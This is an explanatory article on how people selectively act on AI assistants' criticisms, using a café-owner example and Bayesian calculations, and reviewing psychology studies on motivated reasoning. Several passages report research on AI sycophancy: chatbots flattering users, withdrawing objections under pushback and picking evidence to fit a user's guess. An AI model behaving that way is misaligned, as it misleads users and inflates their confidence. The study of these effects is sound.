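# Selective uptake of AI feedback and motivated reasoning

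## What selective uptake of AI feedback is

Selective uptake of AI feedback occurs when people act on the criticisms from an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that are easy to act on and set aside the ones that threaten the plan or belief they came with. The main worry is that someone who has asked for criticism and dealt with some of it may come away more confident than before, even though they never answered the criticisms that mattered most. Research on the subject comes partly from psychology, which has long studied how people treat unwelcome evidence, and partly from recent work on chatbots that flatter their users.

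A café owner, for example, is thinking of opening a second branch and puts its chance of success at 70%. The owner describes the plan to an AI assistant and asks for five objections. Three are serious (the rent, the staffing and a rival café nearby) and two are minor (the name and the opening hours). The owner picks a better name and changes the hours, but dismisses the other three objections because the AI "doesn't know my customers", and now puts the chance of success at 87%.

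A better name and better hours may help, but the problems with the rent, the staffing and the rival remain. The owner dismissed those three objections because the assistant doesn't know the customers. That is true, but the assistant didn't know them when it criticised the opening hours either, and opening hours depend on customers' habits far more than the rent does. If not knowing the customers were a reason to reject any of the five objections, it would be a reason to reject them all.

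An *objection* is one separable criticism of a user's view, plan or text, raised by an AI assistant. *Uptake* is whether the user accepts the objection, answers it with a reason, dismisses it without one, or does not respond to it. (The café owner's remark counts as dismissal, since it names no fault in any particular objection.) *Selective uptake* is uptake that depends on how welcome an objection is, and not only on how strong it is. Calling the owner's uptake selective is therefore a counterfactual claim that the owner would have taken the same point about the rent more seriously if they had been hoping for an excuse to drop the plan.

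### From request to confidence in five steps

The owner asked for criticism, received it, sorted it, responded to it and then revised a probability. Bias can enter at each of these steps, and the kind of bias can differ between them.

At the asking step, the wording of a question can slant the feedback. "What should I fix before the second branch opens?" assumes that the branch will open, and an assistant that answers the question as put will talk about signs and hours. People mostly slant their questions without meaning to. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of, and to write a search term for looking it up. The terms tended to match what the participants already believed (a correlation of 0.34), yet only 8% said they had been trying to confirm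 their beliefs. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek, believe and remember what fits an existing belief, whether or not one wants that belief to be true. In another study, Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Participants' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the query, even though the replies acknowledged the other side.

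Wording also changes how readily a model agrees. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, required 106 models to answer yes or no on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between jobs. When the user began by saying they had settled on an option, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Either option was defensible, so the extra agreement came from the wording. Wording can also affect answers to factual questions. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found that presenting a wrong answer as something "we think", as if the user and model shared the belief, cut accuracy from about 57% to 28%.

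An owner can also be selective by asking again. Replies vary from one run to the next, so an owner who keeps asking will often get a reply they like. Suppose each reply has a 30% chance of leaving out the rent. If the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of three leaves it out is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An owner who keeps that reply and forgets the other two has been selective without dismissing any objections. Pushing back can also work. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which follow-ups as simple as "Are you sure?" could make models change their answers 46% of the time. The study used earlier models, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

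Any fault at the receiving step lies with the assistant. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts warrant. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models Reddit posts about personal conflicts, first as a third party's account and then as the user's own. Depending on the model, 28% to 46% of the verdicts that the person had acted wrongly disappeared when that person was the user. The models became more agreeable or noncommittal far more often than they shifted the other way. In the café example, a sycophantic assistant might soften the rent objection into a suggestion to watch costs, or leave it out.

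Sorting means deciding which objections matter, and this is where *motivated reasoning*, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, naturally comes in. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) separates the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion, and notes that researchers usually keep the term for cases where the second goal wins. The paper describes two accounts of how this happens. In the first, people apply different standards. The owner might compare the new rent with rents in the city centre, where it looks cheap, and not with the takings of the first branch. In the second, people apply different amounts of effort. The owner might accept the point about the name at once but check the rent figures line by line for a mistake. The café owner in the example did little of either, dismissing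 three objections with one remark. But the remark made the dismissal look reasoned, and the paper reports a recurring argument in the literature that people want to appear objective, to themselves as well as to others, even while they reason towards the conclusion they want.

Responding is a separate step from sorting because people can recognise a serious objection and still do nothing about it, or do something else. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, saw an AI recommendation that was either aggressive or conservative, and could then revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to the final portfolios. People who wrongly believed that their first portfolio beat the recommended one revised as much as everyone else, but less of their revision went in the direction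 of the advice. The amount a person changes after feedback is therefore a poor guide to whether the feedback influenced them. A café owner, for example, might change the café's name and hours but leave a serious objection unaddressed.

The last step is revising *confidence*, the probability or certainty a person attaches to a view. Bias enters if the owner treats having been through criticism as evidence for the plan, regardless of what they did with the criticisms. The standard for judging the new number is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often a person turns out to be right. If the owner is well calibrated, about 87 in 100 of the ventures they give an 87% chance should succeed. Confidence is also distinct from how extreme a view is, since a person can be quite certain of a moderate opinion. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* treats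 the two as separate outcomes and finds, in three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics, that flattering chatbots raise both.

### Sycophancy and automation bias are different faults

Selective uptake happens in how the user treats the assistant's reply, while sycophancy is in the reply itself. The two are easy to confuse because both can leave the user overconfident, but the café example contains only selective uptake. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gave some cue about what they believe or want, the reply shifted towards that cue, and the shift made the reply a worse guide to the truth. The owner gave a cue, but the assistant did not shift towards it, since its list included the rent, the staffing and the rival. The reply was therefore not sycophantic, yet the owner's confidence still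 rose from 70% to 87%.

Candid feedback might even make selective uptake easier. A thorough, honest list of objections will include some minor ones, and each minor one the owner fixes adds to their sense of having listened. Training a model not to flatter would not change this.

The assistant, rather than the user, can also be the one who selects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes an ideally rational user whose assistant picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis instead of drawing them from the world as it is. Though unbiased, that user is likely to grow more and more confident in a wrong hypothesis. In the accompanying experiment, ordinary chatbots had the same effect as chatbots instructed to confirm the user's guess.

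The two faults can occur together in the second turn of a conversation. Suppose the owner types "you don't know my customers" and the assistant withdraws its point about the rent. The owner has dismissed an objection, and the assistant has given in to pushback, which *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* lists as a form of sycophancy. But an assistant should change its assessment in response to evidence, such as a year of the owner's sales figures.

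*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is the opposite of wrongly dismissing it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the standard division of such mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A café owner who gave up the second branch because of the list, without checking the rent, would risk an error of commission. One who assumed the five objections were complete, and so never asked about planning permission, would risk an error of omission. *Trusting the Tool* also notes that people often stop using an aid because of its false alarms. They can therefore come to ignore good objections even when their wishes don't influence them.

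A useful measure is *discrimination*, the acceptance rate for sound suggestions minus the acceptance rate for flawed ones. Accepting everything or rejecting everything gives a score of zero. The same person can reject sound suggestions and accept flawed ones in one sitting. The café owner may well have taken the assistant's word about the name without checking whether any customer disliked it.

### A dismissal proves nothing by itself

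Dismissing an objection is often correct. An assistant asked for five objections to a business plan will usually produce five, even if the plan has fewer faults. It also knows less about the business than the owner does. For example, the owner may have already negotiated a lower rent and not mentioned it.

In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students gave written reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestions for improving a proposal. When the AI suggested adding a theory, students justified 24 rejections by saying that the theory contradicted the proposal's argument or was unrelated to it, and another 14 by pointing to factual errors they had spotted. Their reasons for accepting suggestions were weaker, and some were only vague endorsements.

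In Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small business owners a GPT-4 adviser, as reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The average effect on revenues and profits was indistinguishable from zero. Owners who had been doing well beforehand may have gained over 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost nearly 10%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, with the average owner receiving nearly two dozen suggestions, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*. But they chose different suggestions to act on. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the weaker group tended to follow generic tips such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which reduced their margins. The stronger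 group used the assistant well partly by ignoring most of its suggestions, including those tips, and taking up ideas that suited their own business. One cybercafe owner, for example, began renting out gaming accessories.

Even when a dismissal is mistaken, we can't tell its cause from the dismissal alone. The café owner both wants and expects the branch to succeed, and either could make the point about the rent look weak. Hutmacher and colleagues call this an observational equivalence problem, because people usually believe what they want to be true, so wishes and prior beliefs predict the same behaviour. A person with good grounds for a belief should be somewhat suspicious of claims that contradict it. Effort could also explain the owner's choices. Changing a name takes an afternoon, while changing a lease can take months, so even an owner with no illusions might start with the name. Evidence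 of selective uptake therefore has to come from a pattern in which people treat equally strong objections differently depending on how welcome they are.

### The whole chain is still a hypothesis

The full claim is that people ask for criticism, accept the harmless part, dismiss the serious part and end up with more confidence than is justified. *How AI can fuel confirmation bias* raises a related concern, also tentatively, that people might prefer to use AI to justify what they already believe or wish to believe. Researchers have mostly tested the steps in the full claim separately. The 106 models in Parikh's study answered scripted prompts, so those results describe only how assistants behave. The Kenyan trial tracked the effect of real advice on profits, but the difference between stronger and weaker owners shows how well they chose advice, not whether they avoided some of it because it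 was unwelcome. One can't simply combine these results, because the studies used different people and tasks, and some had no human participants.

There is also evidence that sycophantic feedback does not always entrench people's views. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on a series of decisions, then let some of them consult a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chat. Participants also became more confident that they had chosen well. They were somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer, so at least part of that confidence may have been deserved. The experiment did not track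 how each person responded to each objection, so selective uptake could still have occurred within a conversation that helped overall.

*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) comes closer to measuring uptake, with mixed results for the hypothesis. People writing notes on social media posts took up less of the AI's feedback when the AI argued against them, as selective uptake predicts. But they took up no less of it when the post matched their own politics than when it didn't, even though one would expect people to resist unwelcome feedback most when political loyalty is involved.

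## Why answering some objections can raise confidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to check whether the café owner's rise from 70% to 87% was justified. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the branch succeeds divided by the probability that it fails. The owner's *prior* odds, the odds before hearing any objections, are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Each piece of evidence then has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable that evidence would be if the branch were going to succeed, divided by how probable it would be if the branch were going to fail. The rule is:

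new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. In *Key Insight*, an essay on measuring motivated reasoning in politics, Kahan equates the likelihood ratio with what people ordinarily call the weight of the evidence.

Suppose each serious objection (the rent, the staffing and the rival) has a ratio of 1/2, and each minor one (the name and the hours) has a ratio of 0.9. An owner who gives all five their full weight ends up with odds of 2.33 × (1/2)³ × 0.9², or about 0.24, which is a probability of 19%. An owner who counts only the two minor objections ends up with odds of 2.33 × 0.9², or about 1.89, which is a probability of 65%.

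That is 46 points too high, but it is still below 70%. Ignoring an objection means giving it a ratio of 1, so an owner who ignored all five would stay at 70%. Ignoring objections can keep confidence near the prior but can't raise it above that, so something else must explain the 87%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once we know whether the branch will succeed, hearing one objection makes the others no more or less likely. That may be false here, because the points about rent, staffing and the rival could all come from a single worry about thin margins. If so, the owner should apply the ratio of 1/2 only once, and full uptake gives 49% instead of 19%, though both are well below 70%.

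The missing confidence could come from the thought that the plan survived criticism, from real improvements to the plan, or from supporting material that came with the objections.

### "It survived criticism"

The owner asked for objections and accepted none that would make the plan fail, which can be good evidence that the plan is sound. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) study arguments of this kind, such as that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. Logic textbooks traditionally call this a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Hahn and her co-authors reply that the argument's strength depends on how often the test finds a problem that exists and how often it finds nothing when there is no problem.

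If a fatal objection would turn up for 80% of bad plans and 30% of good ones, none would turn up for 20% of bad plans and 70% of good ones. Finding none is therefore 3.5 times as likely if the plan is good. Multiplying the owner's prior odds of 1.89 by 3.5 raises their confidence in the plan from 65% to 87%, the figure in the example.

But those numbers apply to an owner who would have accepted any fatal objection raised. Suppose the owner dismisses nine fatal objections in ten, whatever their merit. The owner then accepts a fatal objection to a bad plan only 8% of the time, and to a good plan 3% of the time. Accepting none is 0.97/0.92, or about 1.05, times as likely with a good plan as with a bad one, so confidence should rise only from 65% to 67%.

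| What the owner does with fatal objections | Ratio for "none accepted" | Confidence, starting from 65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts all of them | 3.5 | 87% |
| Dismisses half, whatever their merit | 1.42 | 73% |
| Dismisses nine in ten, whatever their merit | 1.05 | 67% |
| Dismisses nine in ten if the plan is good, one in ten if it is bad | 3.46 | 87% |

The last row shows that an owner can dismiss a lot of objections and still learn from the exercise, provided the owner is more likely to dismiss false objections than true ones. Even 67% is too high for the café owner, who has read the points about the rent, the staffing and the rival, and should be at 19%. The 67% figure is right for, say, a business partner who hears only that the owner accepted no fatal objection.

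The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2026) argues in *Severe Testing* that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have exposed it if it were false. She adds that a sincere attempt to find flaws isn't enough. The café owner's request for criticism may have been sincere, but a process that catches 8% of bad plans is a weak test. Mayo is arguing against Bayesian methods, which she thinks neglect how researchers select their data. The two approaches don't conflict in this case, though, because the owner's habit of dismissing criticism changes the probability of the outcome and therefore the ratio. The owner's mistake is to use a ratio of 3.5 instead of 1.05, which accounts for the habit.

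How much the criticism covers also matters. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic where a colleague called Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". We can conclude that Smith is coming if everyone has replied, but we can't conclude anything if nobody has. Similarly, an assistant that has never seen the lease can't find a fatal clause in it, so the owner learns nothing about the lease when the assistant doesn't mention one.

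Repeating the request adds less evidence than it appears to. An owner who got a clean report from three runs of the same assistant, and multiplied the odds by 3.5 each time, would go from 65% to 99% confidence. But if the runs share a blind spot, the second and third add almost nothing. For this reason, Willems warns against treating multiple model outputs as independent review in the blog post *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I'm Wrong*.

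People do seem to treat a view as more likely to be right when it survives objections. In experiments by the psychologists Tormala and Petty, people who had resisted a message they thought was strong became more certain of their original view. Those messages did not come from AI assistants. For someone using an assistant, whether the added confidence is justified depends on how well they answered its objections.

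### Repairs and supporting material

Fixing a flaw improves a plan, so some extra confidence is justified. The owner's original 70% allowed for the chance that the name was bad. Replacing the bad name removes that risk, so the probability can rise a little above 70%.

The owner's confidence can't plausibly rise from 70% to 87% this way. That would mean multiplying the odds by about 2.9, so the new name and the new hours would each have to multiply them by about 1.7. Both objections were minor, and leaving either one unfixed would have cut the odds by only a tenth. If each fix multiplied the odds by 1.1, which is optimistic, the owner's confidence would rise to 74%.

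Supporting points could raise confidence more, since chatbots like the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favour arguments for what the user is already inclined to do. Suppose the café owner's assistant mentions a loyal customer base, a growing neighbourhood and a good pastry supplier, and the owner gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The owner's confidence would rise from 65% to 86%. That rise may be justified if these are facts about this café that the owner hadn't already considered. But if the assistant would have found three nice things to say about any café, each point has a ratio of 1 and should leave the owner's confidence unchanged.

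There is some evidence that agreement without reasons does little to raise the confidence of people who are already fairly sure. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's assessment, which was either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". On average, agreement stopped changing people's estimates once they passed about 62%. A simple "good idea" might similarly have little effect on an owner who is already 70% confident. But the AI in this experiment gave no reasons, while chatbots give many.

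### When it is reasonable to discount an objection

An owner who has already negotiated a lower rent can give the rent objection a ratio of 1, because it concerns a rent they will never pay. They can do the same with any objection they already took into account when they settled on 70%. If they had already considered the rival café, for example, lowering the number again would count the rival twice. Kahan makes this point about political experiments, where participants may give no weight to an argument about the death penalty because they evaluated it years ago.

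An objection should also count for less when the critic is unreliable. Suppose a well-informed assistant would object to the rent for 60% of doomed branches and 30% of sound ones, the same 1/2 ratio as before. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the assistant is only producing stock advice, which mentions rent 80% of the time whether the branch is doomed or sound. The ratio becomes 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79, so the objection should still lower confidence, but by much less.

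People can make this kind of adjustment. When Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University how convinced a character in a dialogue should be, the ratings averaged 5.6 out of 10 for arguments from reliable sources and 3.2 for arguments from unreliable ones. The participants had no stake in the dialogues, though, so we can't tell from this result whether people discount as evenly when they care about the answer.

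A critic instructed to find fault will, as Willems argues, find flaws in strong and weak proposals alike. If it produces a serious-sounding objection to 95% of bad plans and 90% of good ones, getting an objection has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, which is almost no evidence against the plan. The owner then has to judge the objection by its content. "Rents on that street are high" could be said of most streets, but the owner can check the accounts to test a claim that the rent would take a third of the branch's revenue.

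Each of these discounts is hard to reconcile with the feeling of having survived criticism. If the assistant knows too little for its objections to count, its failure to find a fatal one doesn't count either. In the extreme case, where the assistant finds fatal objections equally often for good and bad plans, both ratios are 1. The more the café owner is right that the assistant doesn't know the customers, the less reassurance the owner should take from having faced its criticism.

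### How to tell bias from reasonable doubt

The likelihood ratio depends on how often an objection would arise for good plans compared with bad ones, not on what the plan's owner hopes. So it is bias to give two equally strong objections different weights because one is more welcome.

Existing beliefs are harder to rule out than hopes, because a person's prior can legitimately affect how much they trust a critic. Kahan distinguishes confirmation bias, in which the prior sets the likelihood ratio, from motivated reasoning, in which an outside goal sets it. Often the goal has also shaped the prior, so confirmation bias and motivated reasoning can look identical.

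Keeping an opinion also doesn't by itself show bias. An unbiased owner who started at 98% and gave all five objections their full weight would end at 83%, still in favour of the branch.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided these problems by using messages that participants should have given no weight. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on topics such as crime and climate change, each time giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Because participants considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, neither message gave them any evidence about its source. Yet they thought messages that suited their political party were 9 percentage points more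 likely to come from the truthful source.

This is good evidence that motives can affect the weight people give to information, though the information was a one-line claim and not a reasoned objection. In Thaler's model, a motive works like an extra piece of evidence that only the motivated person receives:

log new odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + motive

In this way, wishful thinking alone can raise confidence above the prior. To raise the café owner's confidence from 65% to 87%, it would need to have the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.5. A 9-point gap centred on 50% corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.4, so the other routes probably contribute too.

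Other experiments suggest that wishes have an even smaller effect on average. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), participants saw a coloured ball and judged which of two urns it had come from. The urns sat in one of two carts with different mixtures of balls, so the ball could be explained in two ways. In half of the experiment, one urn paid more if it was the correct one. Given the same information, that payment raised belief in the better-paying urn by 1.7 percentage points overall. The shift was about half a point for the more than 60% of participants who weighed both carts, and 8.4 points for the around 17% who settled on whichever cart fitted the ball best.

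The café owner could also explain the objections in two ways, as signs of a bad plan or of an ignorant critic. Someone who decides the critic is ignorant can dismiss three objections at once, which might be why a wish has more effect on people who reason this way. Qiao also notes that earlier studies disagree about whether people respond more to good news or to bad.

People don't resist AI by default when they have no stake in the answer. In the experiment with photographs, Kovach and colleagues found that people changed their estimates the most when they were nearly certain of them and the AI disagreed.

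### When the assistant does the selecting

So far, the owner has filtered the feedback. But an assistant can also make a user overconfident even when the user weighs every message correctly, and two recent models show how.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, models a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis and a user who takes them for a fair sample. The proof shows that if 70% of a large group of such users state one hypothesis and 30% state its opposite, the group's average belief in the first hypothesis stays at 70%. The group learns nothing, even though each user grows more certain of the hypothesis they first stated.

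Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on a version of Wason's rule-finding task, a psychology experiment from 1960. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guessed the rule. The rule was "three even numbers", but people can easily guess a narrower one, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot then supplied two more sequences that obeyed the true rule, and participants gave their guess and their confidence again each time.

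| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever ordinary GPT-5.1 produced | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The difference in how often people found the rule with contradicting and fitting sequences could be chance, but the difference in confidence is large, even among people who never found the rule. Their confidence fell by 15.8 points with contradicting sequences and rose by 10.5 with fitting ones, a rise that was plainly unearned. The task is abstract, with little at stake, and participants had no criticisms to accept or dismiss. It therefore tests how a biased supply of evidence affects confidence, but not how people choose which feedback to accept.

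In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated longer conversations. In each of 100 rounds, an ideally rational user stated an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot replied with one of two pieces of evidence. Some fraction of the time, the chatbot picked or invented whatever best supported the opinion. A "catastrophic" spiral means the user reached 99% confidence in the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a fully sycophantic one.

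Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them, because selected true facts could still mislead users. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic also did better, but some still spiralled. They were worse at spotting a chatbot that selected true facts than one that made things up. (In a model that Conlon and Schwardmann sketch, users who correctly anticipate the slant can decode it completely.) The spirals occurred in simulations with no human participants, so they show what could happen to a perfect reasoner, but not how often it happens.

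In both models, the user never sees what the chatbot left out, and goes wrong by giving each message its apparent weight. But the café owner could see all five objections, and would have avoided the mistake by giving each its full weight. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) combines the two kinds of bias in one mathematical model, in which the user has biases of their own and likes flattery. Opinion in that model can settle into either of two stable states, one of which is delusional.

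Users who check answers selectively could even lead companies to build biased assistants. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised to users who sometimes check its answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to shift some answers towards what users already believe, even though nobody rewards agreement itself. If they check all answers at the same rate, the best policy is to exaggerate in the other direction. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that people who examine only unwelcome objections may end up with assistants that raise fewer of them.

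### What motivated reasoning might compute

Thaler's formula adds a motive to the evidence but doesn't explain what determines the motive's strength. In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) proposes that the mind first works out the probabilities correctly, then unconsciously chooses the belief with the highest expected value. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain.

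Suppose, with numbers like Rigoli's, that a belief is worth 5 if right and 2 if wrong. The café owner has unconsciously absorbed all five objections and put the branch's chance of success at 19%. Believing in the branch is worth 0.19 × 5 + 0.81 × 2, or 2.57, and believing that it will fail is worth 4.43, so the owner believes that it will fail. But changing one's mind can be embarrassing. If sticking with the original belief earns a bonus of 3, believing in the branch is worth 5.57, and the owner consciously believes in it despite having understood every objection. If a stronger wish to be accurate raises the value of being right from 5 to 15, the same bonus is too small to keep the owner believing in the branch.

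In this model, wanting the branch to succeed does not bias the owner, because success would be equally pleasant whether or not the owner had believed in it. Bias comes only from a stake in the belief itself, such as having told everyone about the new branch. Rigoli points to mixed evidence for wishful thinking and better evidence that people respond to the consequences of being wrong. In one experiment by Harris and colleagues, people judged a child more likely to pick a poisonous apple when their judgement could lead the father to put up a fence. By the same logic, the rent objection should have more influence on an owner who can still back out of the lease.

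Qiao's result is modest evidence against the model here. The better-paying urn paid out regardless of what participants believed, so by Rigoli's reasoning it should have had no effect, but it had a small one.

Rigoli also argues that accounts based purely on inference struggle to explain why some people become more confident after hearing the other side, because on those accounts beliefs should move towards a message or stay the same. But inference can explain the increase when a plan survives criticism. If a capable critic examines a plan closely and finds nothing more serious to object to than its name, even someone with no motive to favour the plan should become more confident in it.

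The model is also limited for studying overconfidence because its measure of confidence isn't a probability and so can't be checked for calibration. It defines confidence as the gap in value between the best belief and the runner-up, which is 1.14 for the owner with the bonus. Rigoli accepts that the model is flexible enough to be partly a "just so" story, and offers it as a way to make theories of motivated reasoning precise enough to test.

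## Laboratory research on how people treat arguments against their views

Psychologists were studying how people treat arguments against their views long before AI assistants existed. Their experiments bear mostly on two steps in the café example, sorting the objections and revising the probability. There is good evidence that people judge opposing arguments more harshly than supporting ones, but much less evidence that hearing opposing arguments makes people more confident in their views. The main exception is that people can become more confident when they notice that they have resisted what they believe is a strong attack.

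### Harsher standards for unwelcome evidence

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 Stanford undergraduates the same two invented studies of the death penalty. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. One study found that it deters murder, and the other found the opposite. The students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.4 and the other −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

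Each study came in two parts, a card with the result and then a description of the method with some criticisms of it. After reading only the result that went against them, supporters reported moving 0.7 points towards the other side. After reading the criticisms too, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.7 points towards their own side.

This fits the psychologist Ziva Kunda's argument in the 1990 paper that gave motivated reasoning its standard definition. Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want "only if they can muster up the evidence necessary to support it" (quoted in Jettinghoff, 2025, *Believe What You Will*), and that they don't realise their wishes have biased the search. On this view, the criticisms gave supporters the justification they needed. An AI assistant that hedges its own objections ("I don't know your area, but the rent looks high") might give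 the café owner a similar justification. But the two-part pattern may not be reliable. When Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated the procedure with 118 people online in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, neither side reported moving towards the opposing view, even after seeing the bare result.

People also check unwelcome results more carefully. In a 1992 experiment by Ditto and Lopez, students tested their saliva for an invented enzyme with a paper strip that never changed colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant an enzyme deficiency took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than those who thought it meant they were healthy. Some of that extra checking could be sensible, and it is at least better than dismissing the result, since it may show that the result is right.

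Taber and Lodge studied the same tendency in politics in 2006. According to *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024), they showed arguments from real interest groups on both sides to students with strong views on gun control or affirmative action, yet many students came away with stronger views than before. Taber and Lodge proposed that people find arguments for their own side more persuasive and put effort into arguing against the others. They called the second tendency *disconfirmation bias*.

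Velez and Liu also found disconfirmation bias in responses to AI-written arguments. They asked 1,782 people to name a political position they cared deeply about, then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write short arguments for or against it. Participants wrote down their thoughts on each argument. About 9% of responses were disparaging when all the arguments supported the participant's position, compared with 25% when all of them opposed it. Participants learned only at the end that an AI had written the arguments, so the result is weak evidence of how people treat a critic they know to be an AI.

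### Bias or distrust?

People can also judge opposing evidence harshly because they distrust its source and, as with the café owner's dismissals, this often looks the same as motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, find this problem in most of the published data on climate change. They conclude that researchers have seldom shown motivated reasoning clearly, not that it is rare.

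It can even be rational to believe the opposite of what an argument concludes. Suppose someone is thinking of opening a café branch in a neighbourhood, and the owner of a rival café who knows the area well advises against it. The advice might be a good sign, because the rival has an interest in keeping competitors out. Druckman and McGrath use this kind of reasoning to explain how an unbiased person could come to believe the opposite of a message. This probably matters less for AI feedback, unless users think the assistant is working against them.

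The remedy depends on whether an owner is biased or distrustful. If the owner rejects the rent objection because they doubt the assistant, the assistant could show its sources or use figures from the owner's accounts. If they reject the objection because they can't face giving up the branch, better figures may not help much.

Jettinghoff, in a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, offers evidence that distrust isn't the whole explanation. In four studies, people were willing to count an anecdote or a single non-expert's opinion as evidence if it supported a belief they preferred. Distrust can explain why someone rejects good evidence, but it doesn't easily explain why they accept bad evidence. (It might explain some of it, if people assume that a source that agrees with them is well informed.)

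The thesis also tests an assumption behind Kunda's argument. Psychologists have generally assumed that people disapprove of biased reasoning and so have to hide their own bias from themselves. When Jettinghoff asked people directly, many approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals influence their factual beliefs. Only people who approved of social and emotional bias went on to show a self-serving bias. In two further experiments, however, even people who said that only evidence should count treated anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral reason to.

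If Jettinghoff is right, some users won't be embarrassed to learn that they dismissed every objection they disliked. A café owner, for example, might reply that you have to believe in a business to make it work.

It is also unclear what triggers motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. The news might provoke motivated reasoning because it spoils a pleasure, or because being a coffee drinker is part of the person's identity. Hutmacher and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but note that similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks unrelated to identity. If the identity explanation is right, selective uptake should be stronger for the café owner, whose business may be a large part of who they are, than for someone asking an assistant to check a routine report.

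The best way to phrase an objection could also depend on the person's identity. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that an appeal to protecting God's creation may persuade a conservative to support climate policy more easily than a critique of capitalism would. An owner who sees themselves as a risk-taker might listen to an objection about the rent if the assistant says that addressing it would help them afford their next risk.

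### Opposing evidence rarely backfires

If people judge opposing evidence harshly enough, reading it might strengthen their original view. Researchers call this a *backfire effect*, backlash or attitude polarisation. Lord and colleagues seemed to find one, but they relied on participants' own reports of how their views had changed, and they had no comparison group that read something else.

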